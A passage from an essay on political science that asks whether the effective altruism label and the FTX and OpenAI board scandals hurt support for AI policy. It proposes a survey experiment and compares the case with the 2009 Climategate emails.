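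n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Two groups need about 3,120 people, which is affordable. Detecting a two-point fall would take roughly 9,800 in each group.

The experiment would be much more useful with a third group, whose members read that effective altruists support the proposal and that Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known donor. If support fell equally in the second and third groups, the label alone would explain the drop, as the label reading predicts. If support fell only in the third group, the fraud would explain it.

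Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether attaching effective altruism's name to an AI proposal changes support for it. Existing surveys of the movement measure only its reputation. Rethink Priorities came nearest when it tested several labels on the public. According to an automated summary posted with *testing framings of ea and longtermism*, "longtermism" was consistently the least popular, reducing global catastrophic risks was fairly well liked, and particular causes such as AI safety did better than broad ideas such as effective altruism. This suggests that association with effective altruism could hurt AI safety groups, but the research did not ask people whether they supported a policy.

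*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that varies who developed an AI regulation, but it compares only governments and private firms. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reported a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said that money from political groups backed by AI companies or their executives would make them less likely to support a candidate. An advocacy group for AI regulation helped run the poll, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. But if the result is even roughly right, a fair experiment should include a group that is told about AI companies' support, because nearly any rich backer may put people off.

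The larger problem is that the general public did not make AI policy. A survey of 500 congressional and agency staff instead, with 250 in each group, could reliably detect only differences of about 12 or 13 percentage points or more. Any experiment run now would also measure the label's effect after the Pentagon's "Americanism" campaign, so it could not show what the name meant to a Senate aide in December 2023.

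### A precedent from climate policy

Researchers did measure a comparable scandal while it was fresh. In November 2009, about three weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics called it "Climategate" and claimed the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Official inquiries rejected that charge but criticised the university for a lack of openness.

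*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from before and after the scandal. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 per cent in November 2008 to 57 per cent in January 2010. Only a minority had heard of the emails, and roughly half of those said they now trusted climate scientists less. The loss of trust occurred mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. The paper did not attribute the whole fall in belief to the emails, because the economy had also collapsed and news coverage of the climate had shrunk. By September 2012, belief that global warming was happening was back at 70 per cent.

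The affair held the public's attention for much less time. *Public Interest in Climate Change over the Past Decade* (Anderegg and Goldsmith, 2014) found that Google searches for terms associated with climate scepticism rose sharply after the emails appeared, but found no effect that lasted more than a few months.

If the OpenAI board crisis had followed the same course, public interest would have been near its height when Trump spoke in Iowa and would have faded by the spring of 2024, long before the election. The damage was concentrated among conservatives, so a small average change across the whole population could hide a larger one among the people who would staff the next Republican administration.

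The comparison is limited for several reasons. The emails seemed to discredit the evidence for climate change itself, while the fraud at FTX had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so one would expect it to do less damage to the issue. The outcomes point the other way, since inquiries cleared the climate scientists of fabricating data and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. Americans had also been divided by party over climate change for years before 2009, so many conservatives were ready to believe the worst, whereas there was no comparable division over AI in 2023. Finally, both studies measured public opinion, which did not follow Washington's on AI risk.

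The scandal's effect on climate policy is no easier to isolate than the effect of the effective-altruist scandals on AI policy. On 7 December 2009, less than three weeks after the emails appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which gave it the authority to regulate them. The House had passed a bill to cap emissions in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010, when unemployment was still high and an election was approaching.

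Opponents of the agency's finding left the kind of record that process tracing needs. Within a few months, companies and state governments had filed petitions that cited the emails as grounds for reconsidering the decision, and in July 2010 the agency rejected them in writing and gave its reasons. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the comments that companies and trade groups sent to the Commerce Department in early 2024, within months of Altman's dismissal.
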